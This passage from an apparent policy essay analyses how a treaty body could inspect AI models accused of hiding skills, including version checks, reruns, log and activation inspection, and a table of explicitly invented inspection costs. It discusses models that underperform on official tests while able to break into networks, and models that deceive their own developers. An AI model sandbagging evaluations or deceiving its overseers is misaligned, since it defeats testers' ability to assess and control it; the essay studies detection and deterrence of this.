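Suppose the version check finds that the developer updated the model after the official test. State A's summer break-in would then be little evidence of what the model could do in the spring. The developer could explain the update, and the experts could rerun the tasks on the older version. If that version still failed after training on one correct solution, the accusation against the model would be much weaker, and the inspection could end without anyone searching the staff's messages.

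Suppose instead that the versions match and the inspector finds a report, dated two weeks before the official test, of the model breaking into a network. If the developer had told the testers that no such result existed, State A would have a strong case that somebody at the company misled them. State A might still not know why the model failed the official test. The experiment could show that the model had the skill, and inspectors would examine the logs and activations for the cause only after that.

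The invented figures from the two-stage model suggest how much a cheap first check might help. In this example, all 100 accused models go through a limited check that costs each developer $1 million. The check sends 70% of the 20 deceptive models and 10% of the 80 honest ones to a full inspection, which costs $40 million and is as accurate as before.

| Rule | Full inspections | Deceptive models exposed | False findings | Total cost to developers |
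|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full inspection of everyone | 100 | 16 | 4 | $4 billion |
| Threshold based on outside evidence | 16 | 6.4 | 0.4 | $640 million |
| Limited check first | 22 | 11.2 | 0.4 | $980 million |

The limited check raises the chance of exposing a deceptive model, once it has been accused, from 32% to 56%, and increases costs by about half. It works better because inspectors see some internal evidence before deciding whether to go further. A developer would also gain less from hiding the outward signs of deception, since the check doesn't depend on them.

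These gains disappear if the first check misses too many deceptive models. If it flagged only 30% of them, the chance of exposure would fall to 24%, just below the 25% needed to deter the developer in the earlier example. A check of documents alone might perform that poorly against a model that had deceived its own developer, because nobody would have written down what it was hiding. When the claim is that a model deceived its developer, the treaty body should be willing to go straight from the version check to the experiment.

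The sequence could also take too long. If each step needed a vote, as some inspection treaties require, State B's allies could delay the process until the model was obsolete. Fixed deadlines and a neutral panel to settle disputes would help. If the suspected skill was dangerous enough, the treaty body could ask State B to restrict the model while the checks continued, since an attacker who found the skill could use it before they were finished.
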